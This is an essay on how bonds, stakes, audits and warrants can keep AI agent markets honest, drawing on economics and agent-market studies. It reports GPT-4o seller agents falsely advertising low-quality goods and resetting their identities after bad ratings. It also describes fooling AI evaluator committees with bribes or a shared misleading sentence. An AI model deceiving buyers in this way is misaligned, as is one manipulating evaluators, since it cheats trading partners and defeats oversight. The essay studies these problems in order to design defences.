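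On blockchains, a bond is usually called a stake, and its automatic forfeiture is called slashing. Slashing works best when a computer can verify the breach. The machines that approve transactions on Ethereum lose part of their stake if they sign two conflicting versions of the ledger, and the two signatures prove the breach. Signatures can't prove facts about the physical world, such as whether a van runs on diesel. *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025) nevertheless proposes stakes for AI agents. An agent would lock up a token that also serves as its identity before doing risky work such as financial trading. It would lose a share of the stake for misconduct, and panels of people and highly rated agents, with stakes of their own, would settle disputes. Chaffer calls the scheme purely theoretical.

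Giving the forfeited money to whoever proves the breach gives the households a reason to watch the street. Under VCG, the households couldn't be paid because they would have exaggerated their harm, but here the payment depends on a test of the van, which exaggeration can't affect. A household might still accuse every passing van in the hope of a mistaken verdict, so challengers should have to put down a deposit that they lose if the courier's claim was true.

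The courier can abuse the reward too. If it expects an inspection, it can challenge itself under a second name and win back its bond. The rules must therefore withhold part of the bond from the challenger, and only that part deters a courier that can accuse itself first. If the arbiter kept the withheld money, it would have a reason to find breaches that never happened.

### How large a bond must be

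Let g be the gain from a lie, p the chance that somebody exposes it, and B the bond. A liar keeps g and loses B with probability p, so honesty pays if

p × B > g.

The courier saves 6 by falsely claiming to drive an electric van, because it avoids the detour. To deter the lie, the bond must exceed 12 if the chance of detection is 50 per cent, 60 if it is 10 per cent, and 600 if it is 1 per cent. No bond is large enough to deter a lie that can never be detected, so bonds can't make a household report truthfully how much it minds the fumes, which nobody else can check.

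The detour's cost is private information, and another courier might save 7 by lying. But no courier can save more than 8, because it can always tell the truth and pay the charge of 8. At a detection rate of 10 per cent, a bond above 80 therefore deters every courier from lying, and nobody has to ask them about their costs. The bond only enforces the charge and can't correct one that is set too low.

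The condition also applies to each claim separately. Suppose one bond of 61 covers ten trips, and there is no verdict until the end. If the courier lies on all ten, it gains 60. The chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, so it expects to lose only about 40. To prevent this, each claim needs its own bond, or someone has to check each claim before the courier makes the next one.

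### Adding a stake to reputation

A bond can work alongside a reputation. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, an agent chooses between honest service and theft, and the market can require it to lock up a share s of its volume v as a stake, which it loses if it steals. Locked money can't earn anything elsewhere, so each unit of stake costs an honest agent an amount a per period. The stake therefore reduces the agent's honest earnings by a·s·v per period and its gain from theft by s·v.

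Gatta and colleagues first ask how large the stake must be if the agent thinks only about the current period. Leaving out the cost of quality, the two options pay the same in that period when

s = (θ − f − κ/v) / (1 − a),

where v is now the largest volume the agent can reach and, as before, θ is the share it can steal, f the fee and κ the reset cost. They call this the myopic staking threshold. A higher stake makes theft unprofitable at any volume, provided that an honest record is worth at least as much as a fresh start. With the figures from the reputation example, and locked money costing 2 per cent per period, the threshold is (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.1)/0.98, or about 36 per cent of volume.

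An agent that cares about its future needs a smaller stake to keep it honest. At a volume of 100, a 20 per cent stake locks up 20, which costs the agent 0.4 per period. Honesty then earns 4.6 per period, worth 46 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. Theft brings in 50, minus the stake of 20 and the reset cost of 10, which leaves 20. Theft therefore pays only if the new identity is worth more than the difference of 26, which requires the agent to regain its full volume within 5 periods. Without a stake, the limit was 15 periods.

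| Stake, share of volume | Value of honesty | Gain from one theft | Theft pays if trade returns within | Value of a newcomer's business if customers wait just long enough to deter theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 40 | 15 periods | 9.3 |
| 10% | 48 | 30 | 9 periods | 16.7 |
| 20% | 46 | 20 | 5 periods | 24.4 |
| 30% | 44 | 10 | 2 periods | 32.1 |
| 36% | 42.8 | 4 | never | 38.5 |

The last column shows an advantage for honest newcomers. With a stake of 20 per cent, customers need to withhold their trade for 6 periods instead of 16, and a newcomer's business is worth 24.4 at the start. A deposit replaces some of the dues that Friedman and Resnick described, and an honest agent gets the deposit back, though it must first find the money.

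Established agents pay for this protection every period, even if they would never steal. The cost depends on what they have to lock up. Gatta and colleagues point out that digital dollars could have earned interest elsewhere, while a token with few other uses is cheaper to tie up. Losing such a token may also hurt the agent less. They also suggest paying interest on stakes to offset the cost. If money cost 14 per cent per period, a 36 per cent stake would use up the whole fee of 5, leaving an honest agent no reason to stay. Gatta and colleagues exclude this case from their analysis, but they warn that such stakes might make theft more attractive.

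They also find that a larger stake never makes an honest agent put more effort into quality and may make it put in less. Good work brings in more volume later, but every extra unit requires more locked money, so the reward for good work shrinks. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. Their calculation assumes that slashing follows every theft. If only one theft in ten led to slashing, a stake of 20 would cost just as much to lock up, but a thief would expect to lose only 2.

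### Warrants in a market of AI agents

A warrant is a bond attached to one claim, which a buyer can challenge. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested warrants in a simulated online market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Each seller decided what quality to produce and what quality to advertise. Buyers saw the advertised quality, a fixed price and the seller's ratings, and they learned the true quality only after paying. In a second version of the market, sellers could also attach warrants. A buyer who received poor goods under a warrant could pay 1 to challenge it and win the seller's deposit.

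A seller's profit on each unit was

P(advertised quality) − C(true quality) − δ × E(advertised quality),

where P is the price, C the production cost and E the deposit. δ is 1 if a buyer successfully challenges the warrant and 0 otherwise. High-quality goods cost 4 to make, sold for 8 and were worth 12 to a buyer. For low-quality goods, the figures were 2, 3 and 4. The deposit was 8 for a claim of high quality and 2 for a claim of low quality.

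| Sale | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly advertised | 4 | 4 |
| Low quality, honestly advertised | 1 | 1 |
| Low quality sold as high, no challenge | 6 | −4 |
| Low quality sold as high, successful challenge | −2 | 3 |

A seller earns 2 more from a lie than from an honest high-quality sale, and the deposit is 8. By the bond condition, lying under a warrant earns less than honesty when buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims, the threshold that Lei and colleagues give. But this threshold applies to a single unit. Each seller could spend 18 per round on production, enough for nine low-quality units or for four high-quality units and one low-quality one. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, nine warranted lies earn 54 − 72p, while the honest mixture earns 17. Buyers would therefore have to challenge just over half of the lies to make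 honesty more profitable over a whole round.

Warrants coincided with large improvements. The figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations.

| | Reputation only | Reputation and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 357.0 ± 33.5 | 461.6 ± 30.9 |
| Honest high-quality units | 216.0 ± 46.0 | 364.6 ± 15.6 |
| Low-quality units sold as high | 45.8 ± 21.5 | 14.0 ± 9.4 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234.0 ± 46.7 | 1,625.4 ± 37.6 |
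| Buyers' total gain | 776.0 ± 258.6 | 1,485.4 ± 72.0 |

False sales fell from 13 to 3 per cent of the total, and the combined gains of buyers and sellers rose by 55 per cent. The extra gains came from an increase in honest high-quality sales, each of which creates a benefit of 8.

The deposits seem to have had no direct effect. The sellers' profit of 1,625.4 is exactly what they would earn if all 14 false sales brought in the full 6, and the buyers' total includes no compensation. So the liars either offered no warrant or sold to buyers who didn't challenge them. A seller interested only in profit would have lied every time and never offered a warrant, because the buyers bought everything with or without one. Such a seller would also have sold only fakes in the reputation-only market, where just 13 per cent of units were fake. GPT-4o was more honest than its incentives required in both markets,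 and more honest still when its instructions described warrants and penalties.

Lei and colleagues also studied the sellers' written reasoning. Sellers wrote a good deal about repairing damaged reputations when the market had only ratings, and more about quality and truthful marketing when it had warrants. They interpret this as a change in how the agents think. But the sellers may partly have been repeating their instructions, since only the instructions for the warrant market mention honest advertising under a warrant and the penalty for misleading claims.

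Lei and colleagues interviewed every seller in every round of the reputation-only market. All the sellers said they would switch to low quality in a final round, and 63 per cent of the answers favoured a new identity after bad reviews. But the questions spelled out the dishonest option, and the one about identities included the premise that the seller's own fraud had ruined its ratings. The sellers' actions are better evidence, and they did reset their identities 10.6 times per run. The same set of results includes 131.6 falsely advertised units per run, almost three times the 45.8 reported in the comparison with warrants, and Lei and colleagues don't explain the difference.

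Another experiment put the sellers under economic pressure through messages in their chat channel. The messages said that platform fees had risen to more than half of revenue, that competitors had cut prices by around a fifth, or that an $8,400 loan payment was due in a week and the account held only $2,100.

| Message | False sales, reputation only | False sales, reputation and warrants |
|---|---|---|
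| Higher fees | 7.4 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 ± 6.6 | 8.0 ± 7.8 |
| Debt | 9.6 ± 8.4 | 1.0 ± 2.2 |

Sellers and buyers both earned more with warrants under all three messages. But warrants did not clearly reduce lying in a price war, because five runs are too few to tell 9.8 from 8.0. Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war squeezes the profit from honest goods, but in the simulation prices and costs stayed the same and only the messages to sellers changed. Oddly, sellers without warrants lied far less under pressure than in the main comparison, where they lied 45.8 times without it. Comparing the two experiments can't isolate the effect of pressure, because sellers could talk to each other in the pressure tests but not in the main comparison.

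Lei and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A more capable agent might notice that it can lie without offering a warrant and still sell everything. In the simulation, challenges always reached the right verdict, and trades harmed nobody except the buyer.

### What human buyers add

Buyers who were willing to refuse goods would solve the problem that remained with GPT-4o's buyers. Lei and colleagues find that if every buyer chose carefully and there were no warrants, buyers would refuse all claims of high quality, and only low-quality goods would trade. With warrants, buyers would accept goods claimed to be high-quality only under a warrant, and would challenge every false warrant. An honest seller would attach a warrant because it costs nothing when the claim is true, while a liar would either lose the deposit or find no customers.

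Experiments with people suggest that buyers favour warranted goods. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports on 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of sales. According to Lei and colleagues, the sellers were language models that advertised deceptively when only ratings restrained them, and less so when they could stake money on their claims. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) also covers 250 people, with 5,208 rounds, and may well draw on the same experiment. In its statistical model, a warrant raised sales almost twice as much as a good reputation did. A warrant also brought forward a product's first sale by nearly half the length of the experiment, which would help a new seller with no ratings.

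The accounts differ on whether honest sellers' profits rose. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* reports no effect, while Lei and colleagues say that profits increased in the experiment by Mehta and colleagues. In either case, honest sellers did not lose profits, though they faced no risk of a mistaken verdict in these experiments.

### Poor entrants and mistaken verdicts

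On the street, if borrowing costs 2 per cent per period, a courier that needs a bond of 81 for one claim per period pays 1.62 per period for it, about a third of its margin of 5. If the chance of detection fell to 1 per cent, the bond would have to exceed 800 and would cost about 16 per period, more than the margin, so even an honest courier would quit. Rare checks with huge penalties can replace frequent checks with smaller ones, as the bond condition implies, only for those who can borrow without limit.

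A courier with savings of 50 can't post the bond, however honest it is, while a large company easily can. A surety, a firm that promises to pay if the courier defaults, could back the courier for a small fee. But the surety first has to decide whether to trust the courier, and a newcomer without a record will get the worst terms. The provider could instead deposit money for all its agents, as long as one bond doesn't have to cover many lies at once. Chaffer worries that wealthy participants could dominate a system in which stakes confer power. The proposed remedies include a limit on each agent's stake and steeper penalties for large holders. A holder could escape both by splitting its money among Sybil identities, unless the system can detect them.

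Mistakes are a more serious objection, because they weaken deterrence as well as hurting the innocent. If an honest courier loses its bond with probability q, the condition becomes

(p − q) × B > g.

Suppose inspectors catch 10 per cent of false claims but also condemn 2 per cent of true ones. The bond must then exceed 75 instead of 60, and an honest courier loses an average of about 1.50 per trip. If inspectors condemned true and false claims equally often, no bond would deter false claims.

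Chaffer proposes letting a panel of people review contested slashing and override automatic penalties in rare cases. This would reduce q, but the money would stay locked during the review. Smaller penalties for minor breaches limit the damage of a mistake but deter less. A bond perhaps should punish one kind of innocent courier, an agent that misread the vehicle records and honestly reported the wrong engine, because the threat of forfeiture gives its provider a reason to fix it.

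### Deposits against harm to outsiders

A warrant on the quality of a parcel service does not help the households that the service harms. A bond helps them only if it backs a claim about the source of the harm, such as the type of engine, and if the penalty rises with the damage. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) studies penalties of this kind for online advertising, where an advert can harm people who took no part in the sale.

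Suppose two advertisers want the same slot. One values it at 10, but its advert would cause harm of 50; the other values it at 9 and would cause no harm. Under VCG, the harmful advertiser wins the slot for 9 because the people harmed don't bid. Parker and colleagues let the auctioneer audit bidders at random after the sale and charge a penalty based on the harm their adverts cause. If the auctioneer wants an expected penalty of 50 and audits one bidder in ten, it charges each harmful bidder it catches 500. The bond condition uses the same calculation, with the gain from lying in place of the harm.

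The harmful advertiser in the example does best to stay away. Because the penalty doesn't depend on the bid, the remaining advertisers still do best to bid their true values. But in the basic version, losing bidders face penalties too. An advertiser that values the slot at 10, causes harm of 8 and expects to win half the time would face an expected penalty of 8 for a slot worth 5 to it on average, so it would stay out even though its advert would do more good than harm. Parker and colleagues also analyse auditing only the winners, which can in principle produce the best possible allocation.

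They combined data from the social network X with research on advertising, and estimated that audits of political adverts on one large platform could be worth $1–10 million per month. They call the figure illustrative and too inaccurate to use as a forecast. Their model assumes that an audit reveals the true harm, which for the van would include how much each household minds. The model also requires no deposit, and an advertiser that owes a penalty of 500 for a slot worth 10 has a strong incentive to disappear without paying. In an open agent market, the penalty would therefore need to be backed by a bond.

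Environmental bonds are the longest-running attempt to secure such payments in advance. In *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (1990), Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed that anyone starting a project with uncertain environmental effects should deposit money equal to the best current estimate of the worst damage it could do. The deposit would earn interest, and the authority would return it as the depositor showed that the damage had not happened or would be smaller than estimated. The depositor, who knows most about the project, would therefore bear the burden of proof.

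American coal mining has used a narrower version since the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977. A mining company posts a bond before it starts to dig. If a regulator decides that the company has failed to restore the land as planned, the company forfeits bond money, which pays for the restoration. Otherwise the regulator releases the bond in stages, the last only after new vegetation has survived for at least five years, or ten in dry regions. Because the bond is based on the cost of repair, nobody has to estimate how much the damage matters to the neighbours. This approach wouldn't work for harm that can't be repaired, such as exhaust fumes that people have already breathed.

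In practice, regulators have struggled to make companies deposit enough. The Act lets them accept a financially strong company's own promise instead of a deposit. Three of the largest coal producers, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of such promises outstanding. Oil and gas companies on federal land did have to post bonds, but the minimum amounts had not changed since 1960 or earlier. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found in *Oil and Gas* (2019) that the bonds averaged $2,122 per well. Plugging a well and restoring the site cost about $20,000 to $145,000.

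In *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (1993), Jason Shogren, Joseph Herriges and Ramu Govindasamy gave reasons to expect such trouble. Companies may lack the cash, the law may restrict the contracts, and whoever holds a bond may be tempted to allege a breach. They concluded that bonds work best when the damage is well understood and reversible, others can observe what the company does, few parties are involved, the time limit is fixed and the bond is fairly small. A van's trip through a street meets several of these conditions better than a coal mine does, because the trip is over in minutes and a test can show what engine the van has.

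The harm can still exceed the bond. Suppose the fumes trigger an asthma attack that costs a child's family 10,000. A bond of 81 still deters a courier from lying about its engine to save 6, because deterrence depends on the courier's gain rather than the child's harm. But the bond pays the family very little and gives the courier almost no reason to prevent accidents. A filter that costs 1 per trip and cuts the chance of such an attack by 0.1 percentage points would prevent an average harm of 10. It would save the courier only about 0.08 in expected forfeiture, so the courier would leave it out unless someone could also make it pay the remaining 9,919.

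## Audits and the incentives of auditors

A bond deters a courier from passing off a diesel van as electric only if somebody might test the engine. If each inspection costs 3, inspecting every van would be a waste, because a detour that costs 6 and prevents harm of 8 makes society only 2 better off. An inspector who depends on the courier for work may also report diesel vans as electric to keep that work.

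### Which reports to check

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, studied risk-sharing agreements between people whose incomes vary and who must pay to verify each other's incomes. If an agreement leaves some income reports unchecked, people will always send whichever unchecked report requires the smallest payment, so the agreement has to demand the same payment after all of them. It can accept a smaller payment only after a report that triggers a check. In an ordinary loan, for example, the borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender examines the borrower's books only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay. Townsend offered this as one explanation of why so many debts take such a simple form.

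On the street, only diesel vans pay the charge of 8. Nobody gains by declaring an electric van as diesel, so inspectors only need to check vans declared electric. They can check just some of these, as long as the fine for a lie is large enough to make up for the lies they miss.

Suppose 100 couriers each want to drive a van down the street every day. Of these, 25 have diesel vans and could take a detour at a cost of 6 each. Without inspections, all 100 declare electric vans. The 25 diesel vans then cause harm of 200, which detours costing 150 would have prevented, so the lies waste 50. To deter lying, the audit rate multiplied by the fine has to be slightly more than 8, the most that any courier can save by lying, as with bonds. The couriers with diesel vans then take the detour, and inspectors only have to choose which of the 75 true declarations to audit.

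| Fine | Audit rate needed | Inspections per day | Cost of inspections | Gain after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50% | 37.5 | 112.5 | −62.5 |
| 36 | 22% | 16.7 | 50 | 0 |
| 80 | 10% | 7.5 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| 800 | 1% | 0.75 | 2.25 | 47.75 |

No courier pays the fine in this table, because none of them lies. A higher fine therefore costs nothing in itself and means fewer inspections are needed. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) argued for heavy fines and rare checks for this reason. Fines have the same limits as bonds, because couriers may lack the money and inspectors make mistakes. If a courier has only 50 to lose, an audit rate of 16 per cent is needed to deter lying, which is still worth its cost of 36 a day. If couriers can't pay more than 36, random auditing costs at least as much as it saves.

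Inspectors can make fewer checks if they have some evidence of who is lying. Suppose a cheap roadside sensor flags 80 per cent of diesel vans and mistakenly flags 10 per cent of electric ones. With a fine of 80, a 10 per cent chance of inspection is enough to deter a liar, so inspectors need to stop only one flagged van in eight. On a normal day, the sensor flags 7.5 of the 75 electric vans and inspectors stop about one of them. The daily cost falls from 22.5 to 2.8. This works as long as couriers can't tell in advance whether the sensor will flag them, because if they learn that it fails in the rain, for example, they will lie on wet days.

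Inspectors also have to keep checking when they never find anything. After months of honest declarations, an inspector will be tempted to save the 3 that an inspection costs, and couriers that notice will start lying again. Letting inspectors keep the fines doesn't fully solve this. With a fine of 80, an inspection pays for itself only if at least 3.75 per cent of declarations are false, so couriers would still lie at about that rate. An authority can avoid the problem by committing to a public lottery that decides which vans to stop.

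Fines don't work against an agent that owns nothing, but an authority may still be able to refuse what the agent asks for. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2014), by Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman, works out the best way to use that power. In their model, someone has a single item to give away and wants it to go where it does the most good. Every candidate wants it, nobody pays anything, and checking a candidate's claim is expensive.

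Suppose the street has room for one van an hour, and the city wants to give the slot to the most urgent parcel. Each parcel's urgency is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and checking one claim costs 0.8. The best rule names one courier in advance as the favourite. If no other courier claims an urgency above 4, the favourite gets the slot without a check. Otherwise the city checks the most urgent claim and grants the slot if the claim is true. Exaggeration never helps, because the city checks every claim that wins a slot, and the favourite's default win doesn't depend on its own report. The rule requires fewer checks, but the slot will sometimes go to a less urgent parcel. If a check cost 3.2, the threshold would rise from 4 to 8, and the favourite would win unchecked much more often.

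Checking an AI agent's conduct can be harder and more expensive than testing an engine. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that even an agent supervising others on the same task doesn't see everything they have read, can't work out their reasoning from the model's parameters, and may get an explanation composed after the decision. An inspector from outside the company who wants to know whether the courier's agent sent a diesel van by mistake or on purpose would face the same obstacles.

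### Making it cheaper to confess

An authority can save some of this effort by persuading offenders to come forward. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to the standard model of random enforcement against harmful acts. If the penalty for confessing is slightly lower than the average penalty for keeping quiet, offenders do better to confess, and the harmful act is still deterred about as much as before.

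Suppose a provider discovers that a faulty vehicle database led its agent to declare 50 diesel trips as electric. Inspectors reviewing old camera footage would have a 10 per cent chance of catching each false declaration, and would impose a fine of 80 for each one they caught. Keeping quiet therefore costs the provider 400 on average. Confessing would cost 4,000 if it had to pay the full fine for every trip, so it would say nothing. At a reduced penalty of 7.9 per trip, confessing would cost 395, slightly less than keeping quiet.

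The authority then knows about all 50 trips, not just the five or so it would have found, and collects almost exactly the 400 of harm they caused. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the authority also spends nothing on detecting those who report themselves, and that offenders face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. That certainty matters to a small firm that could survive a bill of 395 but not an unlucky run of fines.

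The discount for confessing has to match the real risk of keeping quiet, which the authority may not know. If old footage exposes only 5 per cent of false declarations, staying silent costs 200 on average, so nobody will confess and pay 395. A courier that can't pay more than 50 presents the same problem on a smaller scale. Hiding a single trip costs it 5 on average, so it won't volunteer to pay 7.9. The authority could lower the penalty for confessing to 4.9, but a courier that knew this in advance would drive through the street, confess and still save 1.1 compared with taking the detour.

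### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All of these calculations assume that an inspector who finds a diesel engine will report it. The best field evidence on whether inspectors do this comes from Gujarat, India, where factories with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose its auditor and paid for the report. On paper, an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

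Auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each factory in that half an auditor by lottery. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then visited a random 20 per cent of the measuring points without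 warning, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated the auditors' readings.

Accuracy didn't affect an auditor's pay in the first year. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also arranged back-checks at factories under the old rules, which let them compare the two systems.

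| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of airborne particles at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for airborne particles. The back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Most of the invented readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though the last two rows of the table suggest that some auditors kept inventing convenient numbers.

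In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these same firms reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the change didn't come from auditors becoming more honest. The higher fee doesn't explain much by itself either. Duflo and colleagues estimate that it brought in an extra 21,000 rupees per audit, while actually taking the measurements added about 26,000 rupees in costs.

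The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The bonus may have had an effect of its own, because the pollution levels that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began, but that comparison is between two years and isn't randomised. In theory the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would keep attracting business, and if nobody did back-checks, an auditor could collect the larger fee without visiting the factory.

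An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped.

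The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because only the dirtiest factories, which faced the greatest risk of punishment, cleaned up. According to its own records, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity less than 10 per cent of the time when its inspectors found a factory slightly above the limit, but more than 70 per cent of the time when they found one at more than ten times the limit. Better audits made factories take the existing penalties seriously, but those penalties did not rise with every unit of harm, so a factory at one and a half times the limit could still pollute at little risk.

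People who live downstream of a factory usually have no contract with it, so the fall in water pollution benefits outsiders. Few other experiments that changed auditors' incentives have measured the effect on the harm itself. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions, and that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran for longer.

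Gujarat adopted part of the reform in 2015. New software assigns auditors to factories at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can choose the assignments, and the factories pay a fixed price. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines also require a second check of the auditors' work.

### AI models as evaluators

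For a job worth a few cents, agent markets need an evaluator much cheaper than a team of engineers, and an AI model can judge the work almost instantly. ERC-8183, the draft standard for escrow on Ethereum, lets the client appoint any evaluator, and the evaluator deposits no bond. The client can therefore appoint itself, reject good work and take its money back. This reverses the conflict of interest in Gujarat, where the audited party chose the auditor.

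Even an evaluator with no stake in the result may judge badly. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested 14 AI models on 120 answers to users' requests. People had already scored the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4, with 24 answers at each score. Sun and colleagues counted a score of 3 or 4 as good work, which gave 48 good answers and 72 substandard ones. The models received scoring instructions but not the human scores, and approved an answer by giving it at least 3. The results for four versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, show the main pattern. The names of the first three give their size in billions of parameters.

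| Evaluator | Substandard answers approved, of 72 | Good answers not approved, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

The smallest model approved nearly everything. Qwen3.6 Plus, which runs on a remote service, approved less bad work than any other model but also withheld payment from more than half of the good work. It made 41 mistakes in total, compared with 38 for the 9B model, so it was mainly stricter rather than more accurate. Some models also failed to give a verdict. GLM-5.3 gave no usable score for 39 of the 120 answers, almost always because it used up its text allowance first.

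The models' quality only partly explains this result. The human scorers may also have made mistakes, particularly in choosing between a 2 and a 3. The tests covered general requests, with no contract defining what counted as acceptable, and 8 of the 14 models were small enough to run locally. Stronger evaluators with clearer criteria would probably do better.

Sun and colleagues then ran the verdicts through a working copy of the escrow contract, which paid out or refunded as each verdict required in all 3,840 cases. When they relaxed the formatting rules so that the contract could use more of the verdicts, it made 67 more payments, 40 of them for substandard answers.

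A committee of evaluators can approve nearly as many bad answers as a single evaluator, or more. When Sun and colleagues required both Qwen3.5 9B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B to approve an answer, the pair approved 17 of the 19 substandard answers that Qwen had approved alone. Gemma stopped the other two only by failing to give a usable vote. Adding a third model, Ministral 3 3B, and requiring all three to agree reduced the bad approvals to 13, but the committee also rejected or failed to decide on more of the good answers. When two votes out of three were enough, the bad approvals rose to 34, twice as many as with the pair.

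Larger committees didn't help either. Across all possible majority-vote committees of one, three, five or seven of the small models, the median number of bad approvals stayed between 44 and 45 out of 72. Adding members only made the committees' results more alike. Five of the eight small models approved more than half of the substandard answers on their own, so a majority vote often approved them too.

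### Bribes and shared mistakes

Someone can bribe an evaluator to approve bad work. If the evaluator has no bond, the bribe only has to cover the business it would lose if it were caught. An evaluator with a newly created identity has almost no business to lose, so a very small bribe is enough, however much money the escrow holds.

Sun and colleagues calculate how large a bond would prevent this. Suppose payment requires t approvals, each evaluator has deposited b, and an evaluator who falsely approves loses its bond with probability q. It expects to lose q × b, so it won't accept a smaller bribe. Buying t votes costs at least t × q × b, and this exceeds the briber's gain g if

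b > g/(tq).

Suppose a courier wants a certificate saying that its diesel van is electric. The certificate saves 6 on each of 100 trips, so it is worth 600, and five of nine evaluators must approve it. If an evaluator who gives false approval has a 10 per cent chance of losing its bond, each bond must exceed 600/(5 × 0.1) = 1,200 for the five evaluators' combined expected loss to exceed the certificate's value. A single evaluator would need a bond above 6,000. The committee makes each bond smaller, but all nine members must deposit one, which ties up more than 10,800 in total.

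The formula assumes that the rest of the committee votes honestly and that a false approval is punishable even when the bribery fails. The forfeited money must also go to someone unconnected with the courier, or the courier could refund its accomplices. Most importantly, someone must be able to prove that an approval was false. A test can prove this for an engine, but there may never be proof that an essay was poor, so q would be close to zero. Sun and colleagues add that an evaluator that can lose its bond for approving but not for rejecting will tend to reject good work when in doubt.

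Honest evaluators can also make the same mistake, particularly if they run on the same model, read the same sources or follow the same instructions. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if one evaluator's mistake reveals nothing about another's and 1 if they always go wrong together. Suppose each of n evaluators has the same error rate, and each pair has the same correlation. The share of wrong votes then varies as much as it would with

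n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. Nine evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. Adding more hardly helps, because at this correlation the effective number can never exceed 2.

How often the majority is wrong depends on how the evaluators' mistakes are linked, as well as on the effective number. In a simple example from Sun and colleagues, all the evaluators rely on one common judgment with probability ρ and otherwise judge independently. If each evaluator is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the error rates are as follows.

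| Evaluators | Effective number at ρ = 0.5 | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| 9 | 1.8 | 2.0% | 11.0% |
| 99 | 1.98 | almost never | 10.0% |

Half the time, the nine evaluators share a judgment that is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, which alone makes the majority wrong 10 per cent of the time. Adding evaluators does not reduce this 10 per cent. The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, and Sun and colleagues did not estimate the real figure for the models they tested. The calculation also assumes that each evaluator is usually right, which wasn't true of the five small models that approved most of the substandard answers.

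A cheat can exploit a weakness the evaluators share without bribing any of them. If all nine use the same model, one misleading sentence in the courier's paperwork might persuade them all. If finding that sentence costs 50, the attack still costs 50 when the bonds rise from 1,200 to 12,000. Using models from different companies and giving them separate evidence, such as a photograph of the van for one and its registration record for another, addresses this problem more directly than larger bonds do.

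### Auditing for people outside the deal

If a diesel van delivers a parcel on time, nine honest and fully independent evaluators would correctly approve the job, because they only decide whether the client received what it ordered. Somebody would have to ask and pay them to assess the van's effect on households as well.

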